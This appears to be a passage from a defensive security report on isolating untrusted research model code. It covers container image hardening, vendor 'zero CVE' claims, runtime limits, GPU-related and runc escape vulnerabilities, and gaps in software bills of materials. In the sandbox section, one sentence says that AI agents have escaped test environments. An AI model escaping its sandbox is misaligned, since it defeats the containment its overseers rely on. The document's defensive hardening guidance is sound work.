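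Profiling also requires running code that nobody trusts yet, so the profiling run itself needs restrictions. The tool keeps the files that the code opens, so a malicious script that runs during profiling stays in the image. SlimToolKit also keeps data that the container writes during profiling. In one test it left database entries in the finished image, so a laboratory that profiles a model on private data could accidentally publish some of that data with the image.

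The alternative is to start from a small, maintained base image and use a separate build image. The laboratory installs and compiles packages in the build image, which contains compilers, headers and package managers, then copies only the results into the run image. The run image still contains whole packages, including parts that no experiment uses, so it is larger than a profiled one and will have more CVEs. But an experiment can use any function of an installed package without a rebuild. The laboratory can add debugging tools to a copy of the run image and use that copy in restricted runs. Some research code compiles its own GPU operations at startup, so the laboratory has to move that step into the build or keep a compiler in the run image.

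A laboratory can change its code often without rebuilding the image each time if it keeps scripts and data outside the image and attaches them when the container starts. Jebari and colleagues examined the histories of 939 Dockerfiles for training or serving models and found that 44.4% of commits required a rebuild. In 96.4% of those cases, developers had changed only files that the Dockerfile copies into the image, such as scripts, data or settings. The researchers also used a language model to label the purpose of 2,990 such commits, and it attributed 46% of the training rebuilds to experiments. One author checked 300 of the labels and agreed with the main one in 79% of cases. Most of these commits would need no rebuild if the scripts and data were kept outside the image. Changes to lists of dependencies would still need one, because they alter the installed software.

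With this arrangement, evidence about the image no longer covers the scripts, so the laboratory has to identify them separately by commit hash. Even so, a small base with a build image suits research better than profiling, because a missing file can ruin an experiment, while an unused one usually only takes up storage and adds some scan findings. Profiling makes more sense for a fixed job that runs many times, such as a nightly evaluation.

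In the invented example, the laboratory installs the packages in a build image and copies them onto a small Python base. The run image has 230 components instead of 620. At startup, the laboratory mounts the model's five reviewed Python files from a fixed commit in a read-only folder. A researcher who later edits the evaluation script doesn't need a new image, but someone still has to review the edit.

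### What "zero CVE" means

Several companies now sell or give away hardened base images. According to RedMonk's *why hardened images are suddenly everywhere* (2026), Docker made its hardened images free and open source in December 2025, and Chainguard, Broadcom and Google's security company Wiz have their own. Publishers often advertise these images as having zero or "near-zero" CVEs. Chainguard claims that its own images reduce vulnerabilities by over 90%.

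Chainguard's lesson names four steps to zero CVEs: "Minimal, Fresh, Advisory, Patch". The publisher removes packages, rebuilds often from current versions, issues advisories on the CVEs that scanners still report, and patches some flaws itself. Unlike the other steps, an advisory leaves the image unchanged and can affect only the scan result. Publishers can issue it as a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, a machine-readable record of whether a given vulnerability affects a product. A scanner that accepts the statement stops reporting the CVE. The scanning company Aikido, for example, moves findings that Docker has marked as fixed or not affected to an "Ignored" tab, where the user can read Docker's reasons.

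Those reasons may be sound, since an image can include a vulnerable package without using the vulnerable part. But they are the publisher's own judgement, and the publisher benefits from a low count. In *Going deep*, Chainguard alleges that Docker's hardened images suppress some CVEs that the software's original developers have fixed, although Docker has not yet included the fix. Docker's stated reason is that Debian, the Linux distribution on which many of its images are based, has not issued a security advisory for them. Chainguard points out that the lack of an advisory means only that Debian does not consider the fix urgent, and Debian's package may still have the flaw. Chainguard competes with Docker, so its account needs checking. A buyer can check part of it by scanning the image with and without the publisher's VEX statements to see which CVEs the publisher has suppressed. Deciding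 whether the reasons are sound takes someone who understands the software.

Patches that a publisher applies by hand are harder to check. Chainguard's *CGA-5773-42gg-xmc2* is an advisory for a package of MLflow, a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments. It lists the vulnerable component (filelock), the CVE, a severity of 6.3 out of 10, the version in which Chainguard fixed it, and the status change from "Under investigation" to "Fixed". It does not include the code change, so a buyer cannot tell whether the publisher upgraded filelock or edited the code, or whether an edit was complete. To find out, someone has to obtain and read the publisher's build files and patches.

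Publishers also count vulnerabilities differently. *Near zero CVE container images explained*, from another vendor, Minimus, defines near zero as the outcome of a policy under which the publisher removes findings that are unacceptable under agreed rules on severity, exploitability and patch availability. Two images with the same label may therefore have passed different tests, so a laboratory that accepts the label should ask for the rules.

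An accurate scan result of zero known vulnerabilities can soon be out of date. Red Hat notes that a component with no known vulnerabilities at nine in the morning may have one by five in the afternoon. The CVE catalogue has grown by more than 300 entries a day in 2026, so a result of zero is meaningful only with the scan date and the image digest. It also leaves out flaws that have no CVE yet. The Transformers flaw now listed as CVE-2026-4372 had no CVE for 81 days after it was fixed.

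In the invented example, the small Python base image has no reported CVEs. After the laboratory adds PyTorch, the CUDA libraries and Transformers, a scan finds several dozen, all in packages that the base image's publisher did not supply and will not patch.

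## Hardened runtimes: limiting what a container can do to its host

The model's Python files can do whatever the runtime allows, however small the hypothetical image is. The person who starts the container, or the cluster's administrator, chooses the settings and isolation layers that make up a hardened runtime, so the image's publisher cannot supply them.

### Limits that the Linux kernel enforces

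Namespaces give a container its own view of part of the system. A container with its own process namespace cannot see or stop other jobs' processes. A mount namespace limits it to the files the runtime provides, and a network namespace gives it separate network interfaces. A user namespace maps the root account inside the container to an account without special rights on the host, but many installations do not use one. STIG Viewer's *V-260939* (2024), a security rule for one vendor's version of Kubernetes (a widely used orchestrator), warns that containers share the host's user namespace by default. A program that runs as root in such a container and escapes is also root on the host.

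Control groups, or cgroups, limit a container's memory, processor time and number of processes. They stop a faulty job from exhausting the host, but do not affect which host files the job can read. The host's own services need such limits too. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes a flaw in DCGM Exporter, a program that publishes GPU measurements over the network. Outsiders could overload and crash the exporter, and without strict resource limits the load could also slow training jobs on the same machine. The security firm Lava found more than 2,000 servers whose exporters anyone on the internet could read.

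Linux divides the powers of root into about 40 capabilities, such as changing network settings or loading kernel modules. Docker grants a container 14 of them by default, and most model code needs none. Dropping capabilities can put some kernel flaws out of reach. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports on CVE-2026-72018, which lets a user who already has the network-administration capability gain root. Docker withholds that capability by default, but its `--privileged` option, which people sometimes use to get awkward hardware working, grants every capability. Popular images often contain files that run with their owner's privileges, and a related setting, "no new privileges", stops a program from gaining rights by starting one.

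A seccomp filter restricts which system calls a program can make. Docker's default filter blocks around 44 of more than 300, including the calls that load kernel modules. A filter written for one fixed job can block many more. Such a filter suits research code less well, because a small change to a script may require a blocked call, and the researcher then sees only an obscure crash.

Mandatory access control lets an administrator set rules for the whole host that even root in a container cannot change. The two common systems are AppArmor, which ties its rules to file paths, and SELinux, which attaches labels to files and processes. Either can stop a process that has escaped its container from reading the host's files, even where ordinary file permissions would allow it.

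In rootless mode, the program that manages containers runs as an ordinary user, so a process that escapes its container gains that user's rights instead of root's. iCompaas' *CIS Docker Benchmark* includes this among the basic recommendations of the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes secure settings for common software. On a research cluster, however, the ordinary user is the researcher, whose account can read the datasets and credentials that the laboratory wants to protect. Rootless mode also requires the kernel to let ordinary users create user namespaces. Some Linux distributions restrict this because it gives those users access to kernel code otherwise reserved for root.

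A read-only filesystem prevents a program from altering the software in its container. The job still needs somewhere to write, usually one output folder and some temporary space. Folders that the laboratory mounts from shared storage need their own read-only setting.

Outgoing traffic needs a separate limit because Docker normally lets containers connect to the internet and to other containers on the same host over its default network. A laboratory can block all outgoing traffic or allow only listed addresses. If the list includes a model hub, code could send data to its author's account there, because hubs accept uploads as well as downloads. Blocking everything is simpler, and it works for most evaluations if the laboratory puts the weights and packages in place beforehand.

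### The shared kernel and ways to avoid it

Because containers share the host's kernel, one kernel flaw can defeat several of these limits together. Cybernews reports that the security company Depthfirst counted 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026. This count overstates the danger, because since 2024 the kernel's developers have assigned CVEs to almost any bug fix that might affect security, but some of these flaws do let programs escape containers. Root.cz's *Chyba v nf_tables způsobená jedním vykřičníkem umožňuje získat roota* describes CVE-2026-23111, which the developers fixed on 5 February 2026. On 8 June, Exodus Intelligence published a working container escape that it had demonstrated on several Debian and Ubuntu releases. Systems that had not been updated since January were then exposed to anyone able to reuse it.

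Attackers also use old kernel flaws. In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting CVE-2022-0492, a kernel flaw that had been public for four years. The Taiwanese news outlet iThome includes the warning in *容器逃逸*, its collection of reports on container escapes.

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This user-space kernel is an ordinary program that intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself, making only a limited set of calls to the host. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and a few do not run at all. Kata Containers instead starts each container, or small group of containers, in a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. Firecracker, from Amazon, is a program for running such machines, and keeps them small by offering only a few virtual devices.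 An attacker who takes over the kernel inside the virtual machine still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that separates the machine from its host.

Cybernews quotes Depthfirst's advice to move untrusted work to Firecracker or Kata. The advice is sound because hypervisors expose much less code than the Linux kernel does, but virtual machines fail too. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* describes PwnEscape, a flaw with a severity of 9.3 out of 10 that lets a program in a virtual machine read the host's memory and, according to its discoverer, take over the host. The flaw was in the host kernel code that handles the virtual machine's network traffic, so a virtual machine with no network interface could not have triggered it. Developers merged the fix on 14 October 2026, but some distributions had not yet shipped it, and nobody had confirmed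 an attack.

Purpose-built sandboxes have had severe flaws as well. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that Nvidia fixed a flaw, rated 9.9 for severity, that let programs escape its OpenShell sandbox. AI agents have also escaped test environments, so a laboratory that runs code under an agent's control should not depend on a single layer of isolation.

### Why GPU work weakens isolation

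A program in a container uses a GPU through device files that the host makes visible there, and through these files it sends commands directly to Nvidia's driver in the host's kernel. A seccomp filter does little to restrict these commands, because nearly all of them go through one system call that GPU programs need. The driver is also large and needs frequent fixes. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that Nvidia disclosed 98 flaws in its display driver on 30 September 2026, 63 of them high-severity. They cover Windows as well as Linux, so no single cluster has all 98.

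The isolation layers described above protect GPU jobs unevenly. gVisor passes an approved set of driver commands to the host's driver, so a container can still exploit a flaw in how the driver handles one of them. Kata can assign a whole GPU to a virtual machine that has its own copy of the driver, so an attack on the driver damages that machine's kernel first. This setup takes more work, and other jobs cannot use the GPU while it is assigned to the virtual machine. Firecracker has traditionally not supported GPUs.

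The GPU driver's libraries must match the driver's version, so they usually come from the host when the container starts, and a scan of the image does not cover them. The Nvidia Container Toolkit adds these libraries and the device files to the container. It has to run with high privileges on the host while handling an image that may come from a stranger.

Training across several machines also requires a fast network such as InfiniBand. Its adapters can read and write another machine's memory without going through either machine's operating system, so the host's firewall rules do not apply to that traffic. Administrators have to separate users in the InfiniBand network's settings, or keep the adapter out of containers that don't need it.

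Shared storage makes a container escape more serious. Many cluster filesystems rely on each machine to correctly identify the user requesting a file. An attacker with root on one machine may be able to pose as other users and read their files, including data from jobs that never ran on that machine.

### Flaws in the software that starts containers

runc is the program that sets up a container's namespaces, mounts and security settings and then starts it. According to CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), Docker, Podman and Kubernetes all use it by default. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, disclosed three flaws that could each lead to a full escape. Sarai works on containers at the Linux company SUSE and contributed to the discovery. An attacker needs control over how the container mounts files, which a Dockerfile can provide. Laboratories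 that build images from a stranger's Dockerfile are therefore at risk before they run any model.

Different protections worked against the three runc flaws. For two of them, Sarai recommends using a user namespace that excludes the host's root account, or running as a non-root user in the container. For the third, CVE-2025-52881, the advice is to use rootless containers. AppArmor and SELinux were not reliable protection against that flaw because it let an attacker bypass the labels they rely on. The developers of two other runtimes, crun and youki, were preparing patches for similar flaws.

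Updating can also introduce faults, as Ubuntu's first runc update did in some packages. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-2* (2025) announced a corrected update on 24 November 2025. Laboratories should therefore check the version number and repeat their isolation tests after an update.

The table covers these flaws, the main ones in Nvidia's toolkit since 2024 and a later one in runc.

| Flaw | Software and affected versions | Severity | Possible effect | Fixed in |
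|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Nvidia Container Toolkit up to 1.16.1 | 9.0 | A crafted image gains access to the host's files | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | Nvidia Container Toolkit up to 1.17.3 | 8.3 | Same as above, despite the earlier fix | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Nvidia Container Toolkit up to 1.17.7 | 9.0 | An attacker runs code with elevated privileges | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2025-23267 | Nvidia Container Toolkit up to 1.17.7 | 8.5 | A crafted image alters data or disrupts service | 1.17.8 |
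| CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881 | runc, nearly all earlier versions | 7.3 each | Full escape from the container | 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Nvidia Container Toolkit up to 1.19.0 | 8.5 | An attacker runs code, gains privileges or alters data | 1.19.1 |
| CVE-2026-41579 | runc before the fixed versions | 3.3 | A crafted image deletes certain host files or creates links on the host | 1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0 |

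Whether a flaw matters often depends on configuration. *CVE-2024-0132 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that the flaw affects the NVIDIA Container Toolkit's default configuration but not uses of the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way of listing the devices to add to a container. iThome reports that the first fix was incomplete. Positive Technologies' *Nvidia · Nvidia Container Toolkit · CVE-2025-23359* lists the bypass of that fix separately, so a reviewer who checked only for CVE-2024-0132 would have missed it.

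CVE-2025-23266 was in the helper programs that the toolkit runs to prepare a container. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces Nvidia's bulletin, which says CDI users were at risk only with versions before 1.17.5. Administrators who could not update could disable the affected helper. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* rates the flaw "Important" rather than "Critical" because of what an attacker needs beforehand, and treats RHEL AI as unaffected because it uses CDI mode with later versions. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) includes CISA's note of no known exploitation, but CISA made that assessment a day after the CVE was published, so it shows little about what happened later.

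The 2026 successor, CVE-2026-24260, is a race condition, a flaw that depends on the timing of two operations. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), it also affects versions up to 26.3.1 of Nvidia's GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists no suitable workaround, so administrators have to update.

The 2026 runc flaw is minor, but two sites with the same runc version can face different risks from it. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-41579*, Docker adds a read-only layer that blocks the flaw, while Podman and containerd, another widely used runtime, do not. Debian's *CVE-2026-41579* still listed the runc packages in two releases as vulnerable in June 2026, although newer versions had the fix.

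### What the standards ask for

NIST's *Application Container Security Guide* (SP 800-190, 2017) recommends keeping the runtime patched, using seccomp and mandatory access control, controlling outgoing traffic and running containers with read-only root filesystems. It also recommends grouping containers on hosts by purpose and sensitivity, so that an escape exposes only similar work. NIST published the final version on 25 September 2017 and had listed no revision by March 2026. The guide therefore predates the public release of gVisor, Kata Containers and Firecracker, and it gives little guidance on GPUs.

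CIS updates its benchmarks more often. Its Docker benchmark had reached version 1.8.0 by July 2026, and it updated its Kubernetes benchmark to version 2.0.1 in May (CIS, 2026). The Docker benchmark covers the host, the Docker service, images and running containers. For running containers, it recommends dropping unneeded capabilities, limiting memory and the number of processes, keeping the default seccomp filter, and not sharing the host's network or process namespace. It also advises against exposing host devices directly to containers. A GPU job cannot meet this last recommendation, so a reviewer should expect a recorded exception that names the devices and be suspicious if the job has a perfect score.

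Guidance for research clusters comes from a newer NIST publication, SP 800-234, in which Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adapted 60 of NIST's general security controls to high-performance computing, the large shared systems on which many researchers train models. NIST announced the final version on 4 May (*High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, 2026). The draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), explains that these systems differ from ordinary ones because their users write and install their own software, so a list of approved programs would need constant updating. The draft therefore recommends isolating users from one another, running their software without privileges, and keeping it out of the parts of the system that handle management and storage. It also recommends clearing a user's data from a GPU before the next user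 gets it.

The draft makes three concessions to performance that matter for a pre-run review. Encrypting traffic between cluster machines may be impractical, so a private network can be used instead. Scanning large shared filesystems may not be feasible. Some jobs run past the deadline for installing patches, so a host may remain vulnerable after a fix exists. A laboratory that accepts all three is less protected against code that escapes its container, and so has reason to isolate untrusted code more strictly than ordinary jobs.

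Many research clusters use Apptainer, formerly called Singularity, instead of Docker. It needs no central service with root privileges, and a program in an Apptainer container runs as the researcher who started it, even if the image expects root. Its images are normally read-only. Apptainer normally does not use runc, and with the usual GPU option it finds the driver libraries itself instead of calling Nvidia's toolkit. The flaws in the table therefore rarely affect it, but flaws in the kernel and the GPU driver still do.

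Apptainer's default settings do more to protect the cluster from researchers than to protect them from the code they run. The container can access the home directory and current folder, receives environment variables and uses the host's network. Malicious model code can therefore read any access tokens in those files or variables and send them out without escaping the container. Options such as `--containall` hide most of these files and variables, but researchers have to know to use such options, or the laboratory has to set them in a script that starts every untrusted job.

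### Evidence of runtime hardening

A label on an image is not evidence of how the container is run. Docker sells images that comply with the CIS benchmark, but notes that they cover only the benchmark's section on images and that overall compliance depends on the customer's configuration. A written policy or a standard job template is somewhat better evidence, but a researcher may override it at the command line, and one machine in a cluster may be configured differently from the rest.

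The running container's actual configuration is stronger evidence. A reviewer can read each process's capabilities, seccomp mode and user mapping from the kernel, and can use the container software to list the mounts, devices and resource limits. The reviewer should also ask which versions of the kernel, GPU driver, toolkit and runtime are on the machine that will run the job, and should use the vendor's package versions because they reflect backported fixes.

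Settings that look right can still fail to block anything, so the laboratory should also attempt the forbidden actions from inside the container. The table gives examples.

| Limit | Record of the applied setting | Attempt that must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges | Capabilities, user mapping and seccomp mode of the running process | Mount a filesystem |
| Read-only filesystem | List of mounts | Alter an installed Python package |
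| Memory | Cgroup limit for the job | Use more memory than the limit |
| Outgoing traffic | Firewall rules and InfiniBand settings | Connect to an outside address and to another machine in the cluster |
| Credentials and data | List of mounts and environment variables | Read the storage credentials or write to a shared dataset |
| GPUs | List of device files | Use a GPU that belongs to another job |

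Each test needs a control, which is the same attempt made in an ordinary container. If the attempt fails there too, the test may be faulty, for example because the image lacks the program it calls. The laboratory should test with the same image digest, start command and type of machine as in the real run, and repeat the tests after any change to these or to the host's software. Passing the tests is good evidence that the listed limits work, but no evidence against an unknown kernel or driver flaw. That remaining risk is the main reason to run a stranger's code in a virtual machine or on a separate host.

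In the invented example, the laboratory starts the 230-component image as a non-root user with one GPU, a read-only filesystem, no credentials and no outgoing traffic. All the test attempts fail except one, in which the container reaches the storage server through the InfiniBand adapter, because the firewall rules cover only the ordinary network. The evaluation runs on a single machine and doesn't need the adapter, so the administrator removes it from the container, and the attempt then fails. The host has version 1.17.8 of the Nvidia toolkit, which fixes CVE-2025-23266 but not CVE-2026-24260. The image scan did not report this because the toolkit is on the host. The administrator installs version 1.19.1 and repeats the tests before anyone loads the model.

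## Software bills of materials: what they list and what they miss

A laboratory can look up known flaws only in software that it knows it has. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is meant to identify that software by listing a program's components, the components inside those, and how they depend on one another. In December 2021 a severe flaw became public in Log4j, a logging library that thousands of programs include. According to Docker's *What is an SBOM (and Why Can’t You Ship Without One)?*, organisations with current SBOMs found their affected images within minutes, while others spent days tracing dependencies by hand. Docker's software produces SBOMs, so the company has an interest in that comparison, which also assumes that the inventories were complete. *Software Dark Matter* (Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias, 2026) points out that when a similar flaw appeared in the web framework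 React in December 2025, the industry still had no established automated way to determine whether a project contained the affected code.

### One entry, field by field

An SBOM for a container image has one entry for each component. The table shows an invented entry for an invented Python package, `lab-seqtools`.

| Field | Invented value | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | lab-seqtools | Recognise the package |
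| Version | 2.3.1 | Tell whether a flaw in certain versions applies |
| Producer | Example Sequence Project | Find out whom to ask about a flaw |
| Identifier | `pkg:pypi/lab-seqtools@2.3.1` | Look the package up in vulnerability databases |
| Hash | SHA-256, beginning 7c41e09b | Check that a file is the one listed |
| Dependency | Requires NumPy 2.2.6 | Go on to the entry for NumPy |
| Licence | MIT | See the terms of use |

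The identifier is a package URL, a short string made up of the package's type, name and version. The type matters because PyPI, Python's public package index, and a Linux distribution can each have a package with the same name. Ubuntu's own patched OpenSSL package, for example, would be `pkg:deb/ubuntu/openssl@1.1.1-1ubuntu2.1~18.04.6`. The version number includes Ubuntu's suffix, which shows the backported fixes. The US National Vulnerability Database uses an older scheme, Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), which identifies software by vendor and product.

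A package's hash can be hard to supply after installation. Python's installer, pip, usually downloads a package as a single archive, unpacks it and discards the archive. A tool that runs during installation can record the archive's hash, but one that inspects the finished image finds only the unpacked files, so it cannot compute the hash and should mark it as unknown.

The two main file formats are SPDX, an international standard maintained by the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, maintained by the OWASP Foundation, a software security non-profit. Docker describes SPDX as the format for licence compliance and audits, and CycloneDX as the format for security work. Both can hold the fields in the table, and common tools such as Syft and Trivy can generate either format from a container image. For a reviewer, how the author made the list should matter more than its format.

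### What the 2026 Minimum Elements ask for

On 29 July 2026 CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from 13 other countries published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), a common baseline that replaces a 2021 list from the US telecommunications agency NTIA. It has 17 data fields, ten of them new since 2021. The baseline creates no new requirements, but some laws, such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, require manufacturers to provide an SBOM.

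| Fields about | Kept or revised from 2021 | New in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The SBOM itself | Author, timestamp | Author signature, format name, format version, generation context, tool name, tool version, SBOM version |
| Each component | Name, version, producer, identifiers, dependency relationship | Hash value, hash algorithm, licence |

The author is the person or organisation that made the SBOM, and the producer is whoever made the component. They differ whenever a laboratory makes an SBOM for someone else's software, as is usual with research model code. The author's digital signature lets the recipient check who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the list was correct when it was signed.

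The names and versions of the tools matter because different tools produce different lists from the same software. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) found that the choice of tool affects the properties of the SBOM, especially when a project lacks the files that package managers create. Without those files, most tools produced an SBOM with no components. A reviewer who receives a very short list should run a second tool before concluding that the software has few components.

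Six further elements concern practice. Under the coverage rule, an SBOM should list every component, including dependencies of dependencies, whereas the 2021 version required only the top level. The new rule is meant to let recipients, such as reviewers, conclude that they are safe from a new flaw if the component containing it is not listed. However, SBOM authors may leave out files that are not code, so an SBOM can follow the rule and omit a model's weights. Omitting safetensors weights makes sense, but a pickle checkpoint can run code when someone loads it, so a reviewer should ask for it to be listed.

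SBOM authors should also state which data they lack and which they are withholding. For example, an SBOM might list a package's producer as unknown, so the reviewer knows that nobody has traced where the package came from. CISA and its partners advise that recipients may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential data about a component.

Reviewers need to know whether an SBOM is accurate and complete, but the agencies place checks of accuracy, coverage and completeness outside the scope of their document. They suggest only that organisations might use source repositories or tools that analyse compiled programs to find unlisted components. They also write that tools have improved so much since 2021 that recipients can expect accurate data. Recent measurements do not fully support this. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) compared the fields that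 SBOM tools fill in, and every tool was less than 20% accurate on suppliers and licences. Much of the error comes from projects that publish inconsistent or incomplete metadata, which a tool can only copy. Suppliers and licences matter less for finding flaws than names and versions do. *Poking Around in the Dark* found that tools reliably detect components installed by a package manager, so the serious gaps concern components added in other ways.

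### Before, during and after the build

The generation context records when the author made the SBOM and what data was available then. This field deserves more attention than most for research code, because SBOMs made at different stages can list different software.

An SBOM made before the build comes from the source code and its dependency files. The invented repository's dependency file lists a dozen packages, but its original image contained 620 components, so an SBOM based on that file alone would omit most of the image. If the file doesn't fix the versions, and research code seldom does, whoever makes the SBOM has to leave them blank or guess what the installer will choose. Such an SBOM can also list too much. *A Landscape Study of Open Source and Proprietary Tools* (2024) found that many tools copy the dependency file word for word, including any packages the software doesn't use.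 If a researcher runs an SBOM tool in an environment shared by several projects, it will often list everything installed there.

A tool that runs during the build can record the versions that the installer chose. Docker's *How to Generate an SBOM for Container Workflows* recommends this method to anyone who controls the build. A scan after the build works on any image, but it has to infer the contents from package records and file patterns. It often misses libraries compiled into a larger program, dependencies that developers copied into their own code, and system packages installed in an intermediate stage of the build. A laboratory that receives a finished image from a stranger can usually only scan it, unless it rebuilds the image.

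An SBOM of a container image does not include packages that a researcher later installs in the running container. This is common in research. A script fails because a module is missing, the researcher types `pip install`, and the experiment continues with unlisted software. Model code can also install packages without the researcher's approval. The 2024 landscape study found nine tools that analysed finished software, five that worked during the build, and only one that could make an SBOM of a running program. Tools may have improved since then, but the person using one still has to choose the right moment to run it.

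Even with a read-only filesystem, a job can install packages in a temporary folder and import them from there, so the laboratory also has to block the network or limit it to a reviewed package store. For ordinary experiments, a script can save a list of the Python modules in memory at the end of the run, with the file each came from. Comparing this list with the SBOM reveals packages added without any attempt to hide them, but malicious code in the same process could falsify the list.

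Making an SBOM can run untrusted code. *Poking Around in the Dark* describes how one tool, cdxgen, created a Python environment and installed the project's packages to identify them, and how another, ORT, could execute a project's `setup.py` file. A laboratory that uses such options on an unreviewed repository should run the tool in a restricted environment without access to credentials.

### Software that the inventory leaves out

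Software installed by hand is the best-documented gap in SBOMs. A developer may download a program with a command in the Dockerfile, compile a library from source or copy in a finished binary, and no package manager records any of this. Kawaguchi, Hart and Uchiyama (2024), as summarised by Reddypalle and colleagues, examined more than 3,500 Docker Hub images and found that 51% had at least one hand-installed package. Prominent SBOM tools missed between 30% and 70% of these installations. The tools also failed to identify 22.7% of the packages that the containers executed, some of which had known CVEs. The 30% to 70% range covers only hand-installed software, not all the software in an image.

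Reddypalle and colleagues measured the gap in files instead of packages. They took the Debian- and Ubuntu-based images among the 5,000 most downloaded on Docker Hub and checked which files belonged to a known package. On average, 30% of an image's files did not, and the median was 21%. No image had a complete record, but about 22% of them had fewer than 5% of files unaccounted for. They left out each image's first layer, since its supplier is responsible for it. They also counted every file in the standard folders for Python packages as known, including any module that someone had copied there by hand.

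Many unrecorded files are harmless settings or by-products of the build. To find the others, the researchers traced which files the container's starting program could reach and searched for passwords and keys. This left about 1% of all files, few enough for a person to read through. One image, for the certificate tool acme.sh, included a GitHub access token because a command had copied the whole project folder. A later layer deleted the file, but anyone could still extract it from the earlier one. An image for the automation server Jenkins contained ready-made private keys, so every container started from it had the same ones. Both flaws were assigned CVEs, with severities of 8.7 and 9.1 out of 10. A list of packages would have shown neither, and both mistakes are easy to make when packaging a research repository.

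Inventories also fail when a build removes the records they depend on. Bufalino, Blaise and Secci (2025) tested this in *ORCA*, using an official Python 3.10 image with a simple web server installed. They made several versions by deleting or changing different records, then ran six established tools and their own, also called ORCA, on each. The table shows how many packages each tool found in three of the versions.

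| Tool | Original image | System package records deleted | System package records and Linux version deleted, layers compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy | 441 | 11 | 12 |
| Syft, default settings | 448 | 25 | 25 |
| Syft, reading all layers | 448 | 448 | 25 |
| Docker Scout | 585 | 23 | 23 |
| Microsoft's tool | 429 | 429 | 0 |
| Google's tool | 441 | 12 | 12 |
| Amazon Inspector | 587 | 0 | 0 |
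| ORCA | 1,046 | 1,046 | 454 |

The software was the same each time, so the drop in the counts comes entirely from the missing records. A file deleted in a later layer remains in the earlier one, so tools that read every layer could still find the packages in the middle column. Compressing the layers removed these leftover files. Amazon Inspector did not scan the images without package records and displayed no error, so a user could mistake an unscanned image for a clean one. ORCA deliberately includes outdated packages that later layers have replaced, so its high count does not prove that the other tools missed half of the original image. Bufalino and colleagues based all their test images on one Debian and Python image, and the results may differ for other base images.

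When the researchers downloaded software directly from the internet during the build, none of the six tools detected it. ORCA found it by reading the build commands stored with the image. Among 600 popular images from six collections, 187 contained software downloaded this way, but 94 of those were from a single publisher, Bitnami. The researchers found no system package records in 55 images. The images came from well-known registries, and the study assumed that their makers meant no harm, but someone could use the same methods to hide a component.

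An SBOM is more likely to miss components when a laboratory has hardened the image. Profiling tools often delete package records because the model never reads them, and copying programs from a build image to a run image can leave the records behind. The resulting SBOM is short because the records are missing, but a reviewer might conclude that the image is small and safe. Bufalino and colleagues advise developers to copy the dependency files along with the programs. It is also safer to make the SBOM before deleting anything, and then note which components were removed.

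Copied code is harder to detect. A researcher who needs one function from another project often pastes it into a file, and many custom model files begin as an edited copy of a file in Transformers. The copy has no package name or version, so if someone later finds a flaw in the original, no tool will connect the two. CISA and its partners recommend treating copied code as a dependency and listing it as if it were the author's own version of the original project. This depends on the author remembering where the code came from, and a person who commits AI-generated code may not know that it closely follows an existing project.

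Software bills of materials usually omit custom model code entirely. *SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem* (2024) ran several tools on test projects that imported the numerical library NumPy. Only cdxgen ever read the source code, and it did so only in specific cases when it found no dependency file it supported. An import statement gives no version, and its name may differ from the package's, as with `cv2`, which comes from a package called opencv-python. Even a tool that reads imports can at best identify the packages a custom file needs, and the file has no entry of its own unless someone adds one.

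In the invented example, the laboratory makes one SBOM while it builds the run image and another by scanning the finished image. The first lists 230 components and the second only 214. The other 16 are Python packages that were copied from the build image without their metadata folders. The laboratory copies those folders as well, and the two lists then agree. It also compares the lists with the image's files, finds a small program left over from a build script that belongs to no package, and deletes it. Neither SBOM lists the model's five Python files, which are outside the image. The reviewer adds an entry for them by hand, with the publisher as producer, the commit hash as version and a SHA-256 hash for each file.

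### What the G7 guidance adds for models and datasets

Weights and training data don't fit well into an inventory designed for packages. CISA argued in 2023 that SBOMs should include AI models and the data they depend on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) then outlined how such an inventory could work. On 12 May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the group published the detailed version, "SBOM for AI – Minimum Elements". This guidance adds 50 elements, in seven clusters, to the ordinary elements of an SBOM. The table's last column, an assessment of what an outside reviewer could check, is not part of the guidance.

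| Cluster | Elements | Examples | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author, signature and tool | Signature and format |
| System-level properties | 9 | Components, data flows, intended use | Some components and data flows, by inspecting the system |
| Models | 13 | Hash, architecture, training methods, licence | Hash, size and architecture |
| Datasets | 10 | Hash, provenance, sensitivity | Very little unless the data is public |
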